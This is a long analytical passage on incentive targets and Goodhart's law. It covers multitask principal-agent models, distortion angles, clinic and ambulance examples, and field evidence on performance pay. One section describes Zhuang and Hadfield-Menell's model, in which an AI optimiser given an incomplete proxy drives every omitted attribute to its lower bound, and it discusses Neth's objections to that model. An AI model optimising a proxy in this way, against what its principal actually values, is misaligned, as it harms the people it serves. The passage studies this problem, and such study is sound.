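Many specialists doubt that the formative model describes measurement. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject it, with a few exceptions such as Bollen and Diamantopoulos. One difficulty is that the weights can depend on which outcome the researcher wants to predict. Suppose she combines income and education into "social status". Education may count for a lot if she chooses the weights that best predict health, but for less if she chooses the weights that best predict voting. "Social status" then means something different in each study, even though she was supposed to be measuring the same thing.

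If the critics are right, only reflective indicators are measures, and godelski's slogan becomes true almost by definition. Components would still exist, but someone who adds up speed, food and price would be deciding what she values, which anyone setting a target has to do anyway. She can also choose the weights to suit her own priorities, so the objection about shifting weights is less of a problem for her than for the researcher.

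Data may not show which model fits. Researchers often measure companies' digital transformation with an index that counts words in six categories. The six counts could be signs of one underlying attribute, or components that make up the index. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, an audit of that index, concludes that the question is unsettled and that the audit's own data cannot settle it.

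### The quantity and its reading

The best reply to godelski is that the slogan confuses two questions, whether the targeted quantity is part of the goal and whether the instrument measures it accurately. Davies separates them in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, where he says that a count of smallpox cases may be inaccurate, but that this is not the same as Goodhart's law.

A reader of the post objected, with good reason, that a campaign can count only the cases it detects or that people report, and that it could reduce detected cases by testing less. If officials cut testing because their pay depends on the count, the old relationship between detected and actual cases will collapse under pressure, as in Goodhart's original remark. Davies is right to separate the two questions, but separating them does not keep the count accurate.

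Suppose a health service pays an ambulance contractor according to the average speed on a fixed route to hospital. The service wants patients to arrive quickly and in good condition, so speed is a component of what it wants. The speedometer counts turns of the wheel and multiplies them by a stored circumference of 2 metres. If the contractor fits smaller tyres with a circumference of 1.8 metres, the speedometer will show 72 kilometres an hour when the ambulance is travelling at 65. The contractor could also keep the proper tyres and really drive at 72, which makes it harder for the paramedic to treat the patient on the way.

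| What the contractor does | Recorded speed (km/h) | Actual speed (km/h) | Time for 12 km | Care on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives as before | 65 | 65 | 11 minutes | Good |
| Fits smaller tyres | 72 | 65 | 11 minutes | Good |
| Drives faster | 72 | 72 | 10 minutes | Poor |

Smaller tyres make the speedometer read too high, so fitting them can earn a driver the same bonus as driving faster. A sealed satellite tracker would reveal the false reading, but it would not protect the patient from rough driving. Adding a target for the patient's condition on arrival would discourage rough driving, but drivers could still inflate the speedometer reading just as easily.

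The order of the repairs also matters. If the health service installs the tracker first, a contractor who had been fitting small tyres may start driving too fast instead. Patients would then arrive a minute sooner but receive worse care on the way, so a more accurate instrument could leave them worse off.

Animal welfare researchers have met both problems in practice. Browning and Veit, in another commentary on the article, say researchers came to rely on signs of stress such as heart rate and glucocorticoids, a group of hormones. They say that stress is part of welfare, but that the focus on it helps explain why researchers took so long to study animals' positive experiences. John and colleagues add that cortisol, one of these hormones, is not an accurate guide to an animal's emotional state, since stress can involve pleasant arousal as well as fear. A better test would measure fear more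 accurately, but a farm whose animals were calm and bored could still pass it. Browning and Veit recommend a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare.

godelski is right that a principal who adds a component to her list also adds an instrument whose readings someone may be able to falsify. If the contractor's own crew records the patient's condition, the crew's records will need checking as much as the speedometer did. AnthonyMouse is also right that perfect instruments would not make up for anything the principal forgot to ask for.

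The two questions are hardest to separate when people disagree about the goal. Fernández-Dols argues that the problem with goals such as justice and liberty often lies in the goal itself, because no concrete standard captures an idea that people understand in several ways. John and colleagues think he goes too far, since an imperfect proxy can still bring people closer to an ideal they cannot reach. But his point still limits the two-question reply. Two people can agree on every pay figure but disagree about whether equal pay is part of justice or only a sign of it. They may then disagree about whether an equal-pay target is incomplete or misaligned.

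## The view that only the response to effort matters

Economists who study incentive pay judge a target by how the agent's actions would change both the target and the goal, whether the target is a component of the goal or a proxy for it. People who disagree about whether equal pay is part of justice or only a sign of it may still agree about what an employer would do if its funding depended on equal pay.

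### When weak incentives are best

The argument grew out of an attempt to explain why most employees receive a fixed wage. Economists' early models gave the agent a single task and implied that employers should reward good results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained fixed wages by giving the agent several tasks. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

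In the model, the agent decides how much attention to give each task. The principal benefits from all the tasks but has measures of only some of them, and luck can affect the measures. She offers him a fixed sum plus a bonus based on each measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, after which more work becomes unpleasant. Up to that point, the agent works without a bonus and doesn't mind which tasks he does, so he follows the principal's instructions.

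Suppose a homeowner hires a builder who is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. She wants the work done quickly and carefully, and either is useless to her without the other, so let the value of a day's work be the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours he spends on care. She asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 16. Then she adds a small bonus for finishing on time. Only the hours he spends on speed now earn him extra money, so he stops spending any on care. Even if he works ten hours instead of eight, the value of his day's work falls to zero.

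Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus of this sort when the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same attention, even if the agent does not mind risk. They use this result to explain why contracts for home improvements rarely reward punctuality, although contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed does less harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that the reason may simply be that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline.

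A measure can therefore accurately track something the principal needs and still be a bad thing to reward. Holmström says in his Nobel lecture that problems measuring one part of a job can explain why an employer offers no incentive for another part that she measures perfectly. The spaceship buyer who can specify only speed might do better to pay a flat fee to a builder who takes some pride in his ships.

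Tasks do not always compete so fiercely. For an agent with one measured and one unmeasured task, and leaving luck aside, the model gives a simple rule for the best bonus *b*:

*b* = *v*₁ − *d* × *v*₂

Here *v*₁ is the value of an hour's effort on the measured task, *v*₂ is the value of an hour's effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how many hours the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each hour he adds to the measured one. Suppose an hour of teaching either basic skills or creative thinking is worth 10, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking. The best bonus is 5. If each extra hour takes an hour and a half from creative thinking, the formula gives −5. A teacher could easily respond to a negative bonus by letting pupils do badly on purpose, so the school should pay no bonus in that case. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach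 creative thinking, *d* is negative. If each extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to add half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus is 15, more than the hour of basic skills is worth by itself.

An incomplete target may call for a weak bonus or a strong one, depending on how the measured and unmeasured tasks interact. Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for this in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so a strong reward for today's sales gives him little reason to run it down. A salaried manager with the same reward might let the kitchen wear out. Other researchers had already described this pattern, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

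### Baker's condition

In 1992 the economist George Baker published a model of when a bonus on an imperfect measure will make an agent do exactly what the principal would want. Only the agent knows how much good his effort will do in today's circumstances and how much it will add to the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom, discussing an early version, describe the danger as effort made on the wrong occasions.

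The condition takes only a few lines to derive. Let *v* be the value that another unit of effort adds on a particular day, and *m* the amount that it adds to the measure. If effort *e* costs the agent *e*²/2, another unit costs him *e*. Ideally he would keep working until the extra cost equals the extra value, so that *e* = *v*. An agent who gets a bonus *b* for each point on the measure, and does not mind risk, will keep working until the extra cost equals the extra pay, so that *e* = *bm*. He does the ideal amount every day only if, every day:

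*v* = *bm*

The principal sets *b* in advance, so the ratio of effort's effect on the measure to its effect on the value has to be the same in all circumstances. The size of the ratio does not matter, because the bonus can correct for it. If an hour's work always adds twice as much to the measure as to the value, the right bonus is one half. But if the ratio varies, no single bonus is right, and the agent will work too much on days when the measure is easy to move and too little on days when it is not.

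The condition does not depend on the levels of the value or the measure, so a correlation between those levels is irrelevant. Suppose the owner of a ski resort hotel wants profit and considers paying the manager according to the number of guests. Snow increases both, so over the years profits and guest numbers have risen and fallen together almost perfectly. In quiet weeks the manager can raise profit by negotiating with suppliers, but this brings in no guests. In busy weeks she can fill the last few rooms at prices that only just cover their cost, which adds nothing to profit. A bonus based on guest numbers would reward only the work that adds no profit, so the best bonus is zero.

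A measure can also be a good basis for pay when it barely correlates with profit. Suppose each hour of work adds one dollar to profit and one point to the measure, but separate strokes of luck move each by thousands. The correlation between them will be close to zero. A bonus of one dollar a point is still ideal for an agent who does not mind risk, because luck changes his pay by the same amount however hard he works.

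Gibbons (2001) gives a more realistic example in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, while discussing a later paper by Baker. A firm's accounting earnings and its share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so managers whose pay depends on them have reason to neglect the long run. Medical researchers have made the same mistake of relying on a correlation between levels, using blood readings that tracked patients' health until a drug changed the readings. Goodhart's central banks also relied on such a correlation.

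### Distortion as an angle

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that working differently on different days is mathematically the same as dividing effort between tasks, so Baker's condition also applies to a job with many tasks. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics …*, credits Feltham and Xie with developing the standard many-task version in 1994. In this version, *v* is a vector, or list of numbers, showing how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the value, and *m* is a vector showing how much it adds to the measure.

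If each task costs the agent half the square of his effort on it, he responds to a bonus *b* by putting *bm* into the tasks, which means *b* times the first entry of *m* into the first task, and so on. Multiplying the matching entries of *v* and *m* and adding up the results gives their product, *v*·*m*. The agent then creates a value of *b*(*v*·*m*) at a cost of *b*²(*m*·*m*)/2. The difference between the two is greatest when:

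*b* = (*v*·*m*)/(*m*·*m*) = (|*v*|/|*m*|) cos *θ*

Gibbons explains that, on the right-hand side, the ratio of the vectors' lengths, |*v*|/|*m*|, is only a matter of scale, while the angle between them, *θ*, shows how well they are aligned. If the vectors point in the same direction, cos *θ* is 1 and the agent can do everything the principal would want. If they are at right angles, as in the ski hotel, cos *θ* is 0 and the best bonus is zero. In between, the best bonus achieves a share cos² *θ* of the net value that would be possible if the principal could choose the agent's actions.

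This angle is a natural way to quantify distortion, the mismatch between how actions change a measure and how they change the goal. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by how distorted and how risky they are. Risk matters because luck can change a measure, and an agent who dislikes uncertainty will want higher pay to accept it.

Gibbons compares two cases that correspond to an incomplete component and a misaligned proxy. In one, the value depends on both tasks but the measure responds only to the first, so *v* = (1,1) and *m* = (1,0). In the other, the value depends only on the first task but the measure responds to both, so *v* = (1,0) and *m* = (1,1). The angle between *v* and *m* is 45 degrees in both cases, so each measure achieves exactly half of the possible net value. The angle alone does not show whether a measure leaves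 something out or includes something irrelevant.

The best bonus differs between the two measures, however. For the component it is 1, because the bonus encourages nothing harmful. A bonus of 1 on the proxy would lead the agent to do one unit of real work and one unit of useless work. The real work is worth 1, but the total effort also costs 1, so the net value is 0. Cutting the bonus to one half raises the net value to 0.25, the highest possible with this proxy.

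Holmström uses the second case to describe the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank set its branch managers increasingly tough sales goals and checked their results daily, and some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. These accounts raised the managers' measured sales but earned the bank only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more.

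### A component against a proxy

The two faults can be compared in a single job with three actions. Suppose a health service wants a clinic to treat patients successfully and to look after them in ways that medical records don't capture. The clinic can put effort into the quality of treatment, into care, or into gaming, such as choosing which patients will receive a satisfaction survey. Quality and care are each worth 1 per unit of effort and gaming is worth nothing, so *v* = (1,1,0). Each action costs half the square of the effort put into it. Ideally the clinic would put one unit of effort into quality, one into care and none into gaming, which creates a value of 2 at a cost of 1, so the best possible net value is 1.

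The service could pay for successful treatments, which respond only to quality. This target is a pure component, with *m* = (1,0,0). The best bonus is 1, and the clinic provides one unit of quality and nothing else. The value is 1, the cost is 0.5 and the net value is 0.5.

The service could instead pay according to the satisfaction survey, which responds equally to quality, care and gaming. The survey is a contaminated proxy, with *m* = (1,1,1). The best bonus is two thirds, and the clinic puts two thirds of a unit into each action. The value is 1.333, the cost is 0.667 and the net value is 0.667. The proxy is a better target than the component, although a third of the clinic's effort goes into gaming. The proxy's vector is about 35 degrees from the value vector, while the component's is 45 degrees from it.

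The result depends on the value of care and on luck in the measure. If care is worth only half as much as quality, the component (the count of successful treatments) still yields 0.5, but the proxy (the survey) yields only 0.375. If quality is worthless without care, the component yields nothing. In this model, luck in a measure reduces its value by an amount that depends on *rσ*², where *r* is how strongly the agent dislikes risk and *σ*² is the variance of the luck. The survey's net value becomes 4/(6 + 2*rσ*²). If *rσ*² is 1, the survey yields 0.5, the same as a perfectly accurate count of successful treatments. If *rσ*² is higher, the component is the better target.

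The costs of the actions can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that gaming costs the clinic a quarter as much as quality or care. The clinic now does four times as much gaming as treatment for any bonus on the survey. The best bonus falls to one third and the net value to 0.333, so the component is the better measure. The ordinary angle is still 35 degrees, because the survey responds to each action as before and the service wants the same things, so the angle no longer ranks the two measures correctly.

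Schnedler makes a related objection to judging measures by their angle when the agent dislikes risk and luck affects his results. Schnedler compares measures that are equally responsive to effort relative to the luck in them, and proves that the one pointing in the same direction as the value is reliably the best for the principal only if all the tasks are equally difficult and working on one does not make another easier or harder. Otherwise the best measure leans towards the easy tasks, because this exposes the agent to less risk for the effort he makes. In an extreme case, it can put nearly all its weight on a task that creates very little of the value.

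This makes the economists' advice harder to follow. The principal must know how difficult the agent finds each action, as well as what she wants and how the measure works. The agent may have good reason to mislead her about the difficulty.

### What each fault needs

The economists are right that we can't tell which of two measures is better just from the kind of fault each has. A contaminated proxy can beat a pure component, and a change in the cost of gaming can reverse the order. But we can use the kind of fault to decide what to add to a measure. The table gives the results in the clinic example when the service pays for one or two measures at the best rates, with the original costs and luck left out.

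| What the clinic's pay depends on | Best rates | Quality | Care | Gaming | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful treatments (component) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Survey (proxy) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Treatments and a measure of care | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey and a clean measure of quality | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Survey and a measure of gaming | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

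Adding a measure of care to the component solves the problem completely, but adding a clean measure of quality to the proxy helps only a little, even though the service wants quality. The survey is still the only way to reward care, and it rewards gaming just as much. Fixing the proxy requires a measure of gaming, such as an audit of how the clinic chose patients for the survey, with a penalty that cancels the bonus. The same audit would not help with the component, because a clinic paid only for successful treatments has no reason to tamper with the survey.

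The service could also add clean measures of both quality and care, but it would then no longer need the survey, because two components would have replaced the proxy. This supports AnthonyMouse's practical claim that misaligned and incomplete measures need different repairs, but it gives no reason to prefer components in general. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, who analysed how car dealerships pay their managers, similarly treat distortion and manipulation as separate properties of a measure.

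### Repairs without a new measure

Sometimes nobody can measure care or catch all the gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The first can then have a strong bonus without neglecting the unmeasured tasks, because those belong to someone else. A clinic might pay its surgeons by results and its nurses a salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A surgeon who must be both quick and gentle can still sacrifice gentleness for speed. Dividing the work also doesn't help much with a misaligned measure if the person who does the real work can also do the gaming.

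Another option is to hide from the agent how much each measure will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider an agent with two measured tasks who knows which he finds easier, while the principal does not. If he knows how much each task pays, he tends to concentrate too heavily on the easy one. The principal can instead announce that one measure will count for more than the other, and choose which at random after he has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then put effort into both, much as pupils revise the whole syllabus when they don't know the exam questions. The principal has to pay him more to accept the uncertainty, and Ederer and colleagues find that this is worthwhile only if she cares enough about balance. Randomizing does not encourage effort on a task that no measure covers, because the agent knows that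 it will never count.

A principal can also choose an agent whose preferences make up for the faults in the measures. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, show that an employer may do better with a manager who cares more than she does about whatever the firm measures badly than with one who shares her preferences exactly.

In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, a manager divides resources between two aims. She knows better than her employer how useful the resources would be for each aim and how much they would improve the measured results. In their example, a product manager can cut costs, which are easy to measure, or improve quality, which is not. A strong bonus for cutting costs makes her respond to what she knows about costs, but it also leads her to neglect quality. A strong bonus for measured quality would tempt her to game a poor measure. So the employer hires someone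 who naturally favours quality and gives her a strong bonus for cutting costs.

Suppose the employer wants half the budget to go on cutting costs in an average year, and a bonus raises the share that any manager spends on it by an average of 20 percentage points. A manager who shares the employer's preferences would spend 70 per cent. One who would choose 30 per cent without a bonus will spend 50 per cent on average, and will still spend more in years when she sees an unusually good opportunity to save money. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer would use weak incentives for both aims if they compete for the manager's attention, but here the employer can keep the strong incentive to cut costs by hiring the second manager.

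The result depends on the manager knowing something useful that the employer does not, and on the measures being informative but imperfect. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that if the measures are perfect or worthless, the employer should hire someone who shares her preferences. In practice, she also has to find out what candidates really care about, and someone who wants the job has a strong incentive to claim to care about quality.

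Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why many firms that advertise environmental and social commitments tie very little of their executives' pay to them. A firm that sincerely wants to reduce pollution but distrusts the available measures of it might appoint a chief executive who cares about pollution and pay her for financial results. Critics call the practice window dressing, and weak environmental bonuses are consistent with both explanations. It would be more informative to know whether these firms appoint executives who care more about the environment than their boards do.

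In the clinic example, choosing staff carefully can make up for the flaws in either kind of measure, but the service needs different staff for each. If it pays for successful treatments, it needs staff who would look after patients anyway. Staff who provide one unit of care without a bonus would raise the net value from 0.5 to 1. If it pays according to the survey, it needs staff who dislike cheating. If their consciences make gaming four times as burdensome to them as treatment or care, the net value rises from 0.667 to 0.889, even though the survey is no better.

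## What happens to requirements a target leaves out

If a health service pays a clinic only for successful treatments, the clinic gains nothing by stopping its staff from being kind to patients, unless kindness uses resources needed for treatment. In a model from AI research, kindness does use resources that the optimiser needs to raise its score, so the optimiser keeps taking them until none are left for kindness.

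### Why omissions fall to the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something she values. Her utility, *U*, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

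She gives the robot a target that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each one. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until it can't raise the target any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the target a proxy, but she values every attribute in it, so AnthonyMouse would call it an incomplete set of components.

Their example is a system that recommends content to the users of a website. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. The total value is 16. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.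 As it shifts resources towards them, it may pass through a state where all four attributes are 5 and the total value is 20. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The target has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the total value is now also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the target will be at its lower bound. The proof is short:

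1. Suppose the robot has settled in a state where diversity, which is not in the target, is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The target stays the same, but some resources become free, because every attribute uses them.
3. Spend those resources on revenue. Since the cost function is continuous, at least a small increase must be affordable.
4. The target is now higher than before, so the robot had not maximised it after all.

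The proof holds however the robot searches, and it does not require the robot to intend harm. It does not show that the result is bad, because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept, the principal may care so little about the omitted attributes that she is happy to give them up.

### When the loss has no limit

Their second theorem gives a condition under which she will certainly regret it. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are feasible (ignoring the lower bounds) and worth at least *u* to her is compact, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity. Loosely, if she keeps changing the world in any one direction, she will eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or worth less than *u* to her.

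If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete target will bring her utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete target without doing this much damage.

An example from Neth shows how the loss grows. Suppose a principal values happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and her utility is *x* + *y*. The resource constraint is:

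2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so she makes happiness the only target. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the robot drives it to zero and raises happiness to 4.25. If the lower bound is −10 instead, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, and her utility falls from 4.25 to about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, her utility would fall to about −96.

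Neth also gives a case where compactness fails and the target does no harm. The constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the target is *y*. The robot gives up one unit of *x* for each unit of *y*, but the principal values *y* twice as much as *x*, so she benefits from every exchange.

### Neth's two objections

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. One is that it does not show that anything bad will happen, only that it would happen if the lower bounds were low enough. Return to happiness and beauty, with neither able to fall below zero, and compare two starting points. The table assumes that the robot uses up any spare resources before it starts cutting beauty. (The theorems concern only where the robot ends up, so it could take another route.)

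| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Utility | Starting from (2, 2) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| No spare resources left | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

The robot finishes in the same place both times, but a principal who started at (3, 3) has lost 1.75 units of utility, while one who started at (2, 2) has gained 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the first principal is worse off.

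Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. It cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad a state can be. If no state is worth less than zero, for example, then every feasible state is worth at least zero, and the feasible states extend without limit. But the failure can still occur when there is such a limit. Neth shows this by passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the principal still ranks the states in the same order and the robot still ends up in the same corner.

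Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the target then cannot produce the best result, because it pushes every omitted feature to its minimum. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the target then leaves the principal worse off than if she had done nothing.

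In the example, the best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Beauty is well above zero there, so Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. With no beauty, the principal can get at most 4.25, so the target leaves the principal 2.4 units below the best state. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because 4.25 is worse than the utility of 6 there but better than the utility of 4 at the other starting point.

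The new conditions also assume less about value. Compactness can depend on the numerical scale used for utility, but Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to prove, since it states that losing some omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. But the theorem also shows that a persistent optimiser will take the neglect that far. A principal can also consider in advance whether the condition holds. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department can ask whether it would be worse off than now if its papers were as insignificant as possible, however many it published. If so, it should not let anyone maximise the number without limit.

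### Correlated proxies

The proof of the first theorem does not use the assumption that the principal values what is in the target. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers correlated proxies. Suppose the principal cares only about beauty, but makes happiness the target because the two have been correlated in the past. The robot will again finish at (4.25, 0), for the same reason.

Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear under pressure. Happiness and beauty may have risen together while there were spare resources, but a robot short of resources can raise one only by taking from the other.

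Leaving a feature out of the target therefore has the same effect on that feature whether the target is a component of what the principal values or a correlated proxy for it. But she still ends up with 4.25 units of happiness that she wanted if she values both happiness and beauty, and with nothing of value to her if she values only beauty.

### Requirements that cost nothing

The second step of the proof fails if an omitted requirement uses no resources. Someone who favours component targets can reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a great many requirements use none and are satisfied by default. For example, the spaceship buyer does not want the ship's computer to insult the passengers, but she need not write this into the contract, because a builder competing on speed gains nothing by making the computer rude. Meeting other requirements helps to meet the target. If the engines need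 engineers to maintain them during the flight, a builder who wants speed has a reason to keep the engineers alive.

The model's assumption that the cost function rises with every attribute rules out both possibilities. This assumption is reasonable for things that compete for the same money, weight or attention, such as food and fuel on a ship. It is much less plausible for the full set of things a person values, so the theorem does not show that an incomplete target will ruin everything it omits.

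A requirement that is met by default may not stay met, though. Suppose the buyer also wants quiet cabins. A small engine makes little noise, so the builder needs to do nothing extra to keep the cabins quiet. The largest engine is deafening, and soundproofing is heavy. A buyer who had looked only at slow ships would not see the conflict between quiet and speed until builders began to compete hard on speed. A robot is also indifferent to requirements that never conflict with its target, and it may violate them by accident.

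Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider protecting omitted attributes deliberately. If the robot had to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen target would be an equal gain in utility. In the happiness example, the robot would have to stop once it had used up the spare resources. The principal would finish with 6.58 instead of 4.25 if she started at (3, 3), and with 6 if she started at (2, 2). They admit that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Still, a principal who can name an attribute may find it easier to ask the robot not to change it than to say how much it is worth. They also propose changing the target over time.

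### Where unrewarded work fell behind

The robot in the model pursues only the target. Doctors and teachers also have professional standards, habits and consciences, so they may neglect the omitted requirements far less than the theorem predicts. Researchers have studied what happened to omitted requirements in several real schemes, but they could check only those that somebody had recorded anyway.

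In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25 per cent of family doctors' income to their performance on published indicators. The scheme had 76 clinical indicators and 70 others, partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, studied the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not. For each one, they projected the trend from the three years up to 2002–03 and compared the projection with what doctors did. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

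| Type of activity | First year, 2004–05 | Third year, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement, such as checking blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, the differences for unrewarded care were too small to distinguish from zero. By the third year, both kinds of unrewarded care were significantly below the trend. Doran and colleagues conclude that improving rewarded care seems to have done small harm to unrewarded care.

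However, unrewarded care was still improving, though more slowly than projected, and some of the projections were very demanding. In 2000–01, 25 per cent of patients with high blood pressure had a record of a blood glucose test, which the scheme would not reward. The share rose to 46 per cent two years later and 78 per cent in 2006–07, but the projection for that year was 91 per cent. Such fast growth might have slowed anyway. Six of the 23 rewarded activities were also significantly below their projections by the third year, and doctors had no financial reason to neglect those.

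Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the third year from the first two, and the errors were small. But that test looked only one year ahead, while the projections for 2006–07 looked four years ahead. The scheme also began everywhere at once, which left no practices outside it for comparison. There is strong evidence that the scheme improved rewarded care at first, because the jump was sudden and large, but weaker evidence that it harmed unrewarded care.

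Something similar happened in US nursing homes, where the reward was a good reputation. The federal Nursing Home Quality Initiative published homes' scores on some aspects of quality but not others. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores then improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. Consumers became more sensitive to the published measures, so homes stood to gain by improving them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved existing effort towards the published measures.

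Lu found the same pattern among nonprofit homes in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*. The differences between good and bad homes seem to have been larger than those between nonprofit and for-profit ones. In *Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care*, Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) found that, for patients receiving care after a hospital stay, unreported care improved in high-ranking homes and worsened in low-ranking ones. Perhaps the better homes had enough staff or good enough management to improve everything at once, while the worse ones had to choose what to improve.

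Other researchers doubt that the report cards did much. Some states began publishing the scores before others, and *Does information matter* uses this difference to help separate the effect of the policy from a national trend. It finds that the report cards generally had no relation to quality, although homes with more competitors improved more. The scores themselves are also questionable because homes supply much of the information. According to *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, researchers have found that homes substantially under-report at least some of the problems the scores are meant to reveal. Some of the improvement on reported aspects may therefore have come from changes in reporting instead of better care. If so, the scores were misaligned as well as incomplete, and the homes may have diverted less effort from unreported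 care than the figures suggest.

### Where unrewarded results improved

An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a stronger design and found the opposite. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) randomly assigned 300 rural government primary schools to three groups of 100. In the first group, each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' progress. In the second, all the teachers in a school would share a bonus for the school's progress. The third had no bonuses. Bonuses depended only on scores in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In the first year, a teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point above five that average scores rose. A 12-point gain would have earned her 3,500 rupees, at a time when a typical salary was about 8,000 rupees a month. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of annual pay.

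After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses. Scores in these two subjects should have fallen if teachers had taken time from them.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then asked whether teachers had also worked harder on the unrewarded subjects. They predicted each pupil's scores in mathematics and Telugu, the rewarded subjects, from earlier scores and background, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. Pupils who did better than predicted in these subjects also did well in science and social studies. Once the researchers accounted for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science and social studies scores. The most likely explanation is that children who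 had become better at reading and arithmetic could learn more from their other lessons.

The same analysis shows a faint sign of diversion. Among pupils who had made equal progress in the rewarded subjects, those in bonus schools scored about 0.05 standard deviations lower in science in the second year. The difference is only just significant at the 10 per cent level and did not appear in social studies, so it may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the benefit from better reading and arithmetic was much larger.

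The schools also had a lot of room for improvement. An earlier survey had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but 16 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had taught extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to set extra homework and practice tests. Teachers may therefore have done much of the additional work in their free time rather than taking time from science lessons.

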